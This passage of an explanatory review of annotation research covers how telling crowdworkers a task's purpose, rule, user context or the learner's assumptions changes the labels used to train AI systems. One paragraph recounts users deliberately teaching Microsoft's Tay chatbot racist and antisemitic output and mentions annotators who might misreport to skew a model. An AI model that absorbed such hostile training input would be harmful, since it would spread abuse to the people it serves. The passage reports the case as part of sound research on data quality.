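Workers who knew their labels would be thrown away were 7.2 points less accurate at the two-pixel tolerance than those who were told no purpose. The difference was highly significant and held in both countries. The true effect may be larger, because more of the workers who knew their labels would be thrown away dropped out before labelling anything, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that these dropouts would have done worse work than those who stayed.

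The warning that nobody would record the labels also implied that nobody would check them, so a sense of futility may not explain the workers' lower accuracy. Chandler and Kapelner point out that these workers had no incentive to be careful. In a survey after the task, workers who got the warning rated the work about as meaningful as those who were told no purpose, 3.44 against 3.54 on a five-point scale. If the warning didn't make the work feel less meaningful, the missing checks are the more likely cause of the lower accuracy. However, only people who finished the job took the survey, so it missed anyone who quit because the work felt futile.

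In Liu and colleagues' model of effort, annotators guess every time if their pay doesn't depend on checks. The workers with the worthless labels were in nearly that position, yet they still clicked within five pixels of 88% of the cells. Either they took some satisfaction in doing the job properly or they suspected that someone would check their work after all. Mechanical Turk penalises bad work, so that suspicion would have been reasonable.

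Annotators who aren't told the purpose of their work may still guess at it. One worker in the middle group guessed that the "objects" were cells, and found the job mildly interesting as a result. Another suggested using Mechanical Turk workers for similar images in pathology, apparently without knowing that this was the aim. Guesses like these shrink the difference between the groups, and Chandler and Kapelner think the true effect of meaning is larger than the one they measured. But the measured effect may be more useful to a developer, whose annotators will also guess.

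The cancer group learned the purpose of their work, but they were also thanked and told what the objects were. Knowing what the objects were probably didn't help much with clicking on the middle of a blob. The thanks matter more, because the experiment can't separate their effect from that of working for a good cause. Chandler and Kapelner combined the two deliberately, following an earlier laboratory study by Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec that defined labour as meaningful if somebody recognises it or if it has a point.

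In that earlier study, published in 2008, undergraduates assembled Lego models or searched sheets of random letters under a similar falling scale of pay. Chandler and Kapelner report that their results match the earlier ones where the two studies are comparable, including the unclear effect of pointlessness on output. Their experiment therefore partly replicates in a real labour market the laboratory finding about quantity, and it adds a measure of accuracy.

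### What purpose buys

Workers in the cancer group earned seven cents an hour less than those who were told no purpose, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chandler and Kapelner interpret it as a sign that people will accept lower pay for meaningful work. Part of the difference comes from the pay scheme. Each image paid less than the one before, so workers who labelled more images earned less per image. The average was 7.5 cents per image for six images and 7.0 cents for seven. An employer who paid a flat rate would still get more labels from the same workers but wouldn't save anything on each label.

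The gain in volume is still worth having, because mentioning a good cause is free. If a developer uses 23% more labels to have more people mark each image, the part of the error that averages away shrinks by about a fifth, but any bias that all the workers share doesn't change. The job title in the study of lung scans, "Save lives by annotating airways!", may well have helped recruit workers. The evidence from the cancer images suggests it would have done little to help an untrained worker find the airway wall.

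A second experiment on the same platform did find an improvement in quality. Earlier research had found that higher pay attracts workers and speeds them up without improving their work. Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011), in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, suspected that intrinsic motivation, such as the thought of helping others, might improve it. They varied both pay and intrinsic motivation in one experiment and found that intrinsic motivation did make workers' output better. The two also reinforced each other, which surprised the researchers because earlier literature had warned of "crowding out", in which payment weakens people's interest in doing something for its own sake.

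These findings conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval from the cell-marking experiment includes gains of up to four points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also gave every group the same pay scale, so it couldn't show whether purpose helps more at some rates than at others. If Rogstadius and colleagues are right that purpose and pay reinforce each other, purpose should help least on the late images that paid two cents. That is a guess about why the results differ, and testing it would take an experiment that pays some workers a flat rate and others a falling rate.

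The kind of accuracy a task requires matters too. Clicking within two pixels of a point takes good eyesight and a steady mouse as well as care, and one worker in the cancer group apologised for a mouse that was too sensitive even when fully zoomed in. Beyond a certain point, extra effort can't improve such work much. It might help more on tasks where careless and careful answers are far apart, such as checking a link, which takes no skill. Neither experiment measured this kind of care, so they don't show whether a sense of purpose would have made Anthropic's crowdworkers click on the dead links.

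### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

When a task has no correct answer, knowing its purpose can change what people choose as well as how carefully they choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, a standard test of how people value fairness. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

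Participants in the first experiment, recruited through the research platform Prolific, played 24 rounds as the person who accepts or rejects offers. Half of their partners appeared as AI and half as other people. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair. They told all participants that they could return for a second session. They also told the 110 people in the training group that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in that session, and in each round this group saw a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". They told the 103 people in the control group nothing about training.

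The training group rejected more unfair offers and about as many fair ones. The published test statistic converts to a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations in how often people accepted unfair offers, which is fairly small. The researchers' two statistical analyses gave different results on whether training reduced acceptance overall, but both showed that it made people more sensitive to the size of the offer.

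These participants had a selfish reason to be strict, because an AI trained on their rejections might offer them more next time, when the bonuses would also be three times as large. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with three groups. As in the first experiment, one group (127 people) trained an AI that they would meet later, and another (101 people) heard nothing about training. The third group (107 people) trained an AI that only other participants would meet.

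People training an AI for others were just as strict as those who would meet the AI themselves. Their acceptance of unfair offers was about 0.69 standard deviations below the control group's, compared with 0.62 for those who would meet the AI, a difference well within chance. Both groups also rejected somewhat more of the offers that the researchers had classed as fair, mostly those of $4. Training therefore seems to have raised the share people considered acceptable, rather than only making them reject very low offers more often.

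Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. They earned base pay of about 85 cents for six minutes' work, plus a bonus of 5% of what they had won in one randomly chosen round. If each offer came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger sums might change the result, since other studies have found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. Annotators who choose between chatbot responses don't usually lose money by preferring one to the other, so acting on their principles costs them even less.

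### Whether they were really teaching

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this work to five experiments and found the same shift towards rejecting unfair offers in all of them. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from WashU, the researchers' university.

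Some of the variations tested other explanations. The webcam might have made people feel watched, which tends to make people behave well. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer after the researchers removed the webcam icon from the screen. In another variation, the researchers told the training group that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. The results were again remarkably similar, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work.

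That last result supports the idea that self-interest doesn't explain the change, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were teaching the AI. Someone who rejects a low offer to protect the AI's future partners should have less reason to do so when there won't be any. Participants may have imagined the AI being used outside the study, or the mention of training may have reminded them to act on principle, whether or not anyone would benefit. The 2023 experiments also hint at this second explanation, because participants treated AI and human partners alike, with no sign that those training an AI were strict only with the AI.

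Nobody asked the participants what they were trying to do. Kool, the psychologist on the team, told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the AI's role to try to separate impulse from calculation. In three new experiments, the AI would learn to respond to proposals that either the participants or other people would make in a later session. Participants who would later face the AI could accept a low offer to take the money now and also train the AI to accept low offers from them. Anyone who thought it through and cared only about their own earnings should have accepted almost every offer.

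Participants training an AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people in this role rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is good evidence against the theory that people train AI to make money. It is weaker evidence that they rely on intuition, because someone who decided after long reflection that an AI ought to insist on a fair share would also reject unfair offers. To distinguish intuition from deliberation, an experiment would need a case in which the two lead to different choices about fairness.

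The behaviour also persisted when participants in the 2024 research returned two or three days later and played again, this time having been told explicitly that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers at a higher rate. Treiman and colleagues describe the new behaviour as habitual, but five or six minutes seems very little time to form a habit, and some participants may just have remembered how they played and seen no reason to change. Under either explanation, what annotators hear about one project may affect the labels they give on the next.

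### Better data or distorted data

The ultimatum experiments show that people can choose differently once they know their choices will train an AI. Those choices may then not show how people behave, or what they want, when no AI is learning from them, although developers often assume they do. Whether this makes the data less useful depends on what the system should learn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI proposes how to split $10 with a player and is trained to maximize the money it keeps. If ordinary players accept a $3 offer 80% of the time and a $5 offer always, the AI will offer $3, because keeping $7 in 80% of rounds earns it $5.60 on average, while an even split earns it $5.00. If people who know they are training the AI accept $3 only 65% of the time, that offer earns it $4.55 on average, so it switches to the even split.

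If the trainers wanted a fair AI, they got one, because a fairly small change in their behaviour, 15 points on one kind of offer, completely changed the system's policy. But if the developer wanted to predict how ordinary players respond, the data are wrong by the same 15 points, and collecting more would only repeat the error. A company that wanted the best bargain would lose 60 cents a round without knowing why.

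Treiman gave Government Technology an example of how good behaviour could do harm. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive with special care, and the car would learn to drive perfectly. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that never does so might be more dangerous than one that drives like everybody else. The car has to predict what other drivers will do, and unusually careful driving is poor evidence of how people normally drive.

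A chatbot raises both kinds of question. A person may enjoy a flattering reply and still think that chatbots shouldn't flatter people. If a developer asks only which reply they like, they may choose the flattering one, but they may mark it down if they know that their choice will shape an assistant many other people use. The second answer is more useful for deciding how the system ought to behave, but less useful for forecasting customer satisfaction. In Coyne's terms, people should think about the rule they are making when they act as a small legislature, but not when their ordinary reactions serve as evidence.

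Fairness in the ultimatum game is also unusually easy to agree on, since most people think an even split of $10 is fair. People disagree more about how to allocate kidneys fairly, with some putting waiting time first and others age or urgency. Treiman and colleagues raise this example themselves, and it suggests that telling annotators the purpose has a drawback their game was poorly suited to detect. If annotators stop reporting shared reactions and start promoting ideals they disagree on, their labels could become more scattered. A developer who wants a single company rule would then need to supply that rule along with the purpose.

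Some teachers are also hostile. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and users set out to make it racist, sexist and antisemitic. Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours. Tay is a poor guide to how often annotators would sabotage a model, because its users were anonymous volunteers with nothing to lose, whereas paid annotators risk their income. But it does show that people can know they influence an AI and still not want it to be good. Subtler misreporting, by people who exaggerate to pull a result their way, would be harder to spot.

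People who want to teach also need to know how the learner learns. Treiman and colleagues told participants that an AI would learn from their choices but did not say how. The AI might have been learning to maximise its own winnings, to minimise the participant's or to make fair offers. Rejecting a $2 offer would teach an AI with the first goal to offer more, but would count as a success for an AI with the second. The researchers expect that people would change their strategy if they knew the AI's goal, perhaps becoming harsher towards one that sought profit. Telling annotators only that "your answers will train an AI" therefore leaves them to guess most of what they need to know to teach it well.

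### From cells and dollars to chatbot answers

None of these experiments asked people to judge a language model's responses, and none described a product that would use their labels. The closest comparison is the group in the 2023 study that trained an AI for strangers. Like annotators, they knew their choices would shape a system for someone else, but they were playing a game with their own money and had no facts to check.

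Chatbot comparisons combine the two kinds of task. The question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets has a medical answer that an annotator could look up, so extra effort might help, as it might with the cells. The annotator must also judge how cautious an assistant should be, and knowing the purpose might change that judgment, as it did with unfair offers. An annotator who picks the more cautious response after hearing about a pharmacy's website might have checked the medical facts more carefully or decided that the assistant should be more cautious.

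A test could separate these effects by randomly assigning annotators to one of three groups. The first would be told nothing about how their choices will be used, the second that their choices will train a model, and the third what product the model will run and who will use it. All three groups would judge the same pairs of responses for the same flat pay. Some pairs would differ only in a checkable fault, such as a dead link or a wrong dose, and others only in tone or caution. If knowing the purpose makes annotators work harder, they should catch more of the faults. If it makes them try to teach the model, their choices should change on the pairs that differ in tone or caution. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the product details matter or whether it is enough to know that the choices will train a model.

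Such a test should also record how many pairs each person completes, since a group that stays longer may get tired or start to rush. Each annotator should belong to only one group. If the same people worked first with instructions that stated the purpose and then with instructions that left it out, the test might find no difference because the first instructions were still influencing their work.

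## Experiments that give annotators the rule, the user's situation or the learner's assumptions

Annotators who know that their labels will train an AI still have to guess what to look for. A developer could instead show them the rule to apply, describe the person who asked the question, or explain how the learning algorithm will interpret their choices. Researchers have tried all three, and some experiments combined two or more.

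### Reporting facts and judging violations

Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and the landlord wants software that can spot forbidden dogs in photographs. To get training data, he could show workers the rule and ask whether each dog breaks it, or he could ask three factual questions about each dog and let a computer apply the rule. Both methods should logically produce the same verdicts, but the second seems safer because workers who have never seen the rule can't let their opinion of it affect their answers.

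In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators produced different labels when asked to identify facts than when asked to apply a rule. The researchers wrote four codes: a pet code, a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code banned three features, and an item with any one of them broke the code. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers labelled each item in each condition. Workers in the fact group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. Workers in the rule group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

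The fact group's answers produced more violations than the rule group's in all four settings. The share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. On some items the rule group had more violations, so the average gap per item, ignoring its direction, was a little larger, at about 20 points for meals and pets and 10 points for clothing and comments.

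The share of items with a statistically significant gap ranged from 3.5% of comments to 37.8% of meals. Chance alone could explain the figure for comments, because up to 5% of items could pass this test even if the two groups judged alike. But the average gap across all 2,000 comments was far too consistent to be chance. With only 20 labels from each group, the test would also miss many modest gaps on single items.

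The effect was largest for borderline items. Among meals on which at least 20% of the fact group disagreed with the rest of that group, 63% received significantly different verdicts from the two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so an ordinary stream of photographs would probably contain fewer borderline cases.

Asking several questions instead of one gives workers more chances to report a violation by mistake. If a worker has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes to each of three questions, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 27%. This doesn't fully explain the extra violations, because the rule group was also less likely to report the individual features, for 11 of the 12 features in the four codes. Workers were less willing to call a dog large when that would get it banned. In checks on part of the data, it made no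 significant difference whether workers gave their verdict before or after their reasons, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. A worker who wrongly labels a dog as forbidden might cause its owner to lose their home, whereas a mistake about the dog's size only misdescribes a photograph. This explanation fits the finding that workers tended to judge close calls as non-violations, but the experiment didn't test it.

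### Why the situation didn't replace the rule

The rule group also knew something about the setting. A dog that seems large in a small apartment might not seem large on a farm, and an outfit that shows too much skin for an office might be fine for a night out. If knowing the setting explained the gap, a developer could keep asking factual questions and describe the setting to annotators.

A third group of workers therefore answered the factual questions with a description of the situation but not the rule. They learned that the purpose was to identify dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces", meals that were "healthy and wholesome", clothes suitable for an office or school, or comments that were "respectful".

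Verdicts based on this group's answers still differed significantly from the rule group's, both on average and on as many as half of the borderline items. Describing the situation had no detectable effect on the labels for meals and pets, but it raised the share of comments with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. One possible reason is that "respectful" suggests a stricter test than the forum's code, which banned only threats, obscene language and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion.

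This result helps distinguish giving annotators context from giving them the standard. A standard defines what counts and how strong the case must be before annotators say yes. All three groups knew what counted, since the questions named every banned feature. Workers who learned only the situation knew where the dog would live, but they did not know that a yes would be a verdict against the dog, so they had no reason to require a stronger case.

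The written rule didn't say how strong the case had to be either. Workers in the rule group seem to have decided that themselves once they knew they were judging a violation. The rule therefore gave them both the standard and part of the purpose, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Another group, told that any yes would count as a violation but still asked only the factual questions, could have helped separate the two.

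The same distinction complicates the earlier hate speech experiment, in which detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. Balagopalan and colleagues regard all its labels as factual, because annotators reported whether a post was hateful rather than whether it broke a platform's policy. If they are right, even annotators who apply a long definition consistently might label posts differently when asked whether to penalise the person who posted them.

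A developer of the pharmacy assistant could face this problem too. The developer could ask annotators whether each response mentions a serious risk and credit those that do, or ask which response better follows the safety rule. The two approaches may produce different labels, even if annotators know that the user is 74 and takes lisinopril.

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items that the rule group had judged. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

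For comments, training the smaller of two text models on rule-based labels instead of factual ones raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, while keeping the factual labels and using the larger model raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. These results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the comparison across all four settings.

These tests count the rule group's verdicts as correct, which makes sense if the software is supposed to judge violations as people do. A landlord who wanted a strict ban might prefer the fact group's labels, but no landlord or school had written these codes, so the researchers couldn't ask the rule-makers which labels they wanted. The comparison also wasn't a strict randomised experiment. The researchers released each condition's tasks in successive batches and prevented workers from switching conditions. The effect persisted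 after they adjusted for workers' age and gender. They also paid slightly more for judging the rule than for reporting facts, because it took longer.

### Judging a chatbot's answer for a particular user

Context should matter most when the best answer to a question depends on it. Someone with high blood pressure who asks "Is coffee good for you?" needs to hear about a risk that other people may not have. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test chatbots. Three AI models all labeled 1,881 of them as needing more context.

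The researchers had the models supply that context as follow-up questions and answers. For the question about coffee, a follow-up might be "Do you have hypertension?", with the answer "Yes". Queries had about nine follow-ups on average. Human evaluators then compared responses from three pairs of chatbots in three settings. In the first, nobody had the context. In the second, only the evaluators had it, and in the third, the chatbots also had it when they wrote their responses. Each setting used 100 queries per pair and three evaluators per comparison, which gave 2,700 ratings in total.

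| | Nobody had context | Only evaluators had it | Evaluators and chatbots had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across the three pairs | 66–71% | 71–75% | 74–76% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% to 49% | 41% to 51% | 53% to 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | 59% to 38% | 46% to 36% | 56% to 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% to 54% | 37% to 50% | 49% to 34% |

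The lower three rows give the share of comparisons each chatbot won by majority vote, and the rest were ties. Agreement is the average share of evaluators who gave the most common answer. It rose by 3 to 5 points when only evaluators had the context and by 3 to 9 points when the chatbots had it too. For human evaluators, only the 9-point gain was statistically significant. Agreement among AI judges rose by 3 to 11 points, and all of those gains were significant.

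The measure overstates human agreement, since two out of three people will often agree by chance. Three evaluators who chose at random, and called a tie one time in ten, would score about 69%. Evaluators without the context therefore agreed about as often as if they had been guessing, and those with it agreed only somewhat more often.

Two of the human rankings reversed, but only when the chatbots also had the context. The chatbots' responses had changed too, so GPT-4o may have overtaken Gemini because it used the details better. When only the evaluators had the context, human annotators kept the same chatbot ahead in every pair, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9. AI judges reversed all three rankings in that setting. The human reversals are therefore weak evidence that better-informed people choose different winners. Each human percentage also rests on only 80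 to 93 queries, after Malaviya and colleagues excluded those without a clear majority.

Context seemed to change what evaluators paid attention to. They explained each choice in writing, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about surface qualities, such as tone, length and formatting, and those about content, such as relevance and correctness. The share about surface qualities fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when evaluators had context. This is promising for developers who worry that annotators reward a pleasant tone without checking the substance.

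However, the evaluators with context also had to check each response against every follow-up answer before they chose a winner. That checklist alone could have drawn their attention to content. Some follow-up answers also specified how long or how technical the response should be, which is closer to a standard than to a fact about the user. When one response met more of the listed needs than the other, agreement among evaluators was 77% to 83%. Counting the needs each response met may have helped them as much as knowing about the user. Giving some evaluators the same details without the checklist would separate the two explanations.

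Even a large rise in agreement wouldn't show that the evaluators had chosen the right response, because the users were fictional. Malaviya and colleagues asked 251 people to check a sample of the context, and these people judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. These checks make it likely that the invented users resemble real ones, but no real person with high blood pressure said which answer about coffee was more useful.

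### How much of a conversation to show

In a real chat, much of the missing context is in the user's earlier messages, so a developer has to decide how many of them annotators should read. *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) tested this with 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each response for relevance (whether the film matched the request), and three, who also saw the user's next message, judged its usefulness on a three-point scale.

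The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance.

| Earlier conversation shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request or stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

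Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation rated more responses as relevant and useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that these workers rated responses favourably because they had no evidence against them. For example, a worker who doesn't know that the user asked for a comedy has no reason to object to a horror film. Missing context therefore seems to give workers a shared bias towards approval.

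Seeing the full conversation helped workers agree on relevance but not on usefulness. Sometimes the recommender repeated a film the user had already mentioned, and the user then said they would watch it. The reply suggests that the recommendation was useful, even though it seemed to add nothing to the earlier messages. The standard didn't cover such cases, and showing workers more of the conversation can't provide the rule they need.

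Workers agreed most when they saw only the first request, which also saved them from reading the whole conversation. This worked better than either kind of text that GPT-4 wrote, perhaps because GPT-4 sometimes misrepresented the conversation. But these users tended to keep the same preference throughout, so showing only the first request might not work for people who change their minds. Siro and colleagues also warn that workers who saw only the request may have agreed on a wrong usefulness rating.

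The study had no ratings from the original users, so it can't show how much context brings annotators' answers closest to what users thought. Usefulness ratings made with no earlier messages matched those made with the full conversation only 15% of the time, so the amount of context clearly affected the labels. With 40 responses and three workers per judgement, small differences in kappa may be due to chance. The study gives good reason to test how much context annotators need for each question.

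### Telling raters about a writer's dialect

Sometimes annotators lack context about who wrote a text. Some words that would be offensive from an outsider are ordinary or friendly in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets. The classifier wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English associated with white speakers.

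They then tested whether context would change the labels. Separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, and each group gave every tweet five ratings. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's dialect, as estimated by software, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race.

Workers judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings in the control group, 33.1% when they were given the dialect, and 30.1% when they were given the author's likely race. They found the tweets personally offensive in 26.9% of ratings in the control group and 18.0% when given the likely race. The drop to 23.2% when given the dialect was not significant.

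But the workers' instructions also explained that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples of words that African Americans use harmlessly. This guidance gave workers a standard for interpreting the dialect label and taught them about usage that most of them probably didn't know. Workers could follow it without understanding the tweet, so we can't tell what effect the dialect label would have had alone.

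The instructions also included a warning that workers might be offered fewer tasks in future if their answers were very different from what the researchers wanted, which gave workers a reason to comply. Sap and colleagues raise the possibility that workers changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Either motive could reduce the number of tweets labelled offensive even if workers' reactions to the tweets stayed the same.

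The change in labels doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong, because a hint can move labels away from the truth as easily as towards it. Later researchers sometimes treated it as proof. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), for example, assumes the original labels were wrong because workers who knew the dialect and race did not mark the tweets as abusive. Linguistic research on how speakers of the dialect understand these words, cited by Sap and colleagues, is better evidence, and it makes it likely that many of the new labels were more accurate. But the experiment didn't compare them with the judgement of people who speak the dialect, and about 75% of its workers were white.

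The effect may also depend on who receives the information. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, cautions that drawing attention to race can sometimes strengthen annotators' prejudices. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured how annotators' identities and beliefs affect their toxicity ratings. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Telling such people the author's race might lead them to judge more harshly, so offensive labels could have risen among some annotators even though they fell on average.

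### What the learner thinks a choice means

Annotators who know the rule and the situation can still mislead an algorithm that misinterprets their choices. Milli and Dragan studied this problem by changing a robot's assumptions about people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried changing people's choices to fit the algorithm's assumptions.

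The experiments used a driving game in which people compared two short segments of a vehicle's path. In the paper's example, the vehicle loses one point for every move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. One segment collects coins, while the other makes better progress towards the destination. People might prefer the segment that has earned more points so far or the one that shows better driving.

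An algorithm has to assume either partial return or regret. Partial return is the total reward earned within the path. Regret is the reward the driver gave up by not making the best possible moves. Suppose, with invented distances, that the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On one path, it collects two coins in three moves and ends eight moves away, with no coins left. On the other, it drives straight towards the destination for three moves and ends two moves away.

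| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best further reward | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final score | 41 | 45 |
| Regret, when the best score from the start is 45 | 4 | 0 |

The coin path has the higher partial return, and the direct path has the lower regret. The algorithm converts the difference between the two paths' scores, d, into a probability that people choose the better-scoring path, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Under the partial-return assumption, d is 2, which gives an 88% chance that they choose the coin path. Under the regret assumption, d is 4, which gives a 98% chance that they choose the direct path.

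A wrong assumption can make the algorithm learn the wrong values. Suppose people choose the direct path because it shows better driving, but the algorithm assumes they chose by partial return. Both paths contain three moves and differ only in their coins, so the algorithm will infer that people dislike coins.

### Showing, training and rewording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the game's point values but hid those values from the learning algorithm, which had to infer them from people's choices. The researchers could therefore check the learned reward against the true one. They then tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to each assumption.

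In one experiment, participants saw each path's partial return or regret on the screen but were not told to use it. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities, practiced with feedback, and were asked to choose by it. The last experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage choosing by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage choosing by regret.

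The table shows how many choices matched the assumption with and without each intervention. The last column shows whether the reward learned from the intervention group led to near-optimal driving more often than the reward learned from the control group.

| Intervention | Assumption | Matching choices, control group | Matching choices, with intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
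| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Without any intervention, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return in every experiment, which left less room for training to increase agreement with regret. But partial return is the more common assumption in RLHF, so developers have a reason to change either the algorithm or the instructions.

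Showing annotators the quantities worked for both assumptions, but a developer could rarely do this in practice, because calculating them requires the true reward, which is what the developer is trying to learn from annotators. The result mainly shows that people will use such information when they have it.

Training people to use partial return changed their choices in the original game but didn't help the algorithm learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the paths participants compared. Most pairs contained paths of equal length, so adding the same bonus to every move would raise both totals equally. Even choices that closely followed the algorithm's assumption therefore couldn't show whether each move had a cost or a benefit. This matters because a vehicle that gains points for moving can score more by never arriving. When the researchers added 50 artificial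 comparisons in which one path reached the destination early, the learned reward improved.

The researchers also tested whether training would carry over from the delivery game to one with a spaceship, different obstacles and different point values. Training on partial return carried over, but after training on regret, the share of choices that matched regret stayed at about 73%. Participants trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, with average difficulty ratings of 2.4 and 1.2 out of 7. They also felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. They also suggest that people were already choosing mostly by regret, an explanation that seems at least as important.

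The learned reward in the spaceship game improved even for the group trained on regret. The training is an unlikely cause, because these participants' choices were no closer to regret than the control group's. Each condition had only ten people, and the researchers compared the learned rewards by looking at performance curves, without a significance test. Differences between a few individuals could explain the improvement.

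Rewording the question was the easiest intervention but had a smaller effect. Asking about immediate outcomes significantly increased choices based on partial return, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect on choices based on regret. The learned reward improved in both cases, but each condition had only nine participants.

In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the reworded questions had no significant effect in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people weigh how the path turned out, including luck, but it significantly increased their tendency to judge the driver's decisions. A developer who rewords a question would therefore need to test how annotators interpret it.

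Participants who learned to use a quantity also took about twice as long as those who didn't, so the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75. The researchers excluded people who failed checks of whether they understood the game and were paying attention. This removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment in the original game and 33 of 60 from the experiment with reworded questions. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the group trained on regret, so those who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

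Participants could also learn to apply a rule they didn't fully accept. In the original game, people trained on partial return rated how often they agreed with their rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. When someone picks the coin path because the instructions favour the higher score so far, the choice no longer shows which path they think is better. That choice may help an algorithm that assumes partial return, but a developer who later reuses the data with an algorithm that assumes regret would misread it, so the instructions would have to stay with the labels.

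The distinction has little effect on most chatbot training today, in which annotators compare complete responses to a single prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks. An annotator comparing two AI agents after their first hour of work on a program could prefer the one that has written more working code or the one that has spent the hour finding the right design. Unless they are told which to prefer, annotators may choose differently, but the algorithm will interpret all their choices the same way.

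## Experts and crowdworkers judging the same material

A developer can show annotators the rule, the user's situation and the learner's assumptions, but has to hire people who already have expertise, which usually costs more. The argument for paying more is based largely on studies in which experts and crowdworkers judge the same material and the experts do better, or at least reach different verdicts.

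People hired as experts differ from crowdworkers in more than subject knowledge, though. They tend to earn more, pass stricter selection and rate more items each, and any of these could improve their ratings. These studies also didn't vary what raters knew about how their ratings would be used, so even clearly better ratings from experts aren't evidence that annotators do better when they know the purpose.

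### Professionals and crowdworkers on one scale

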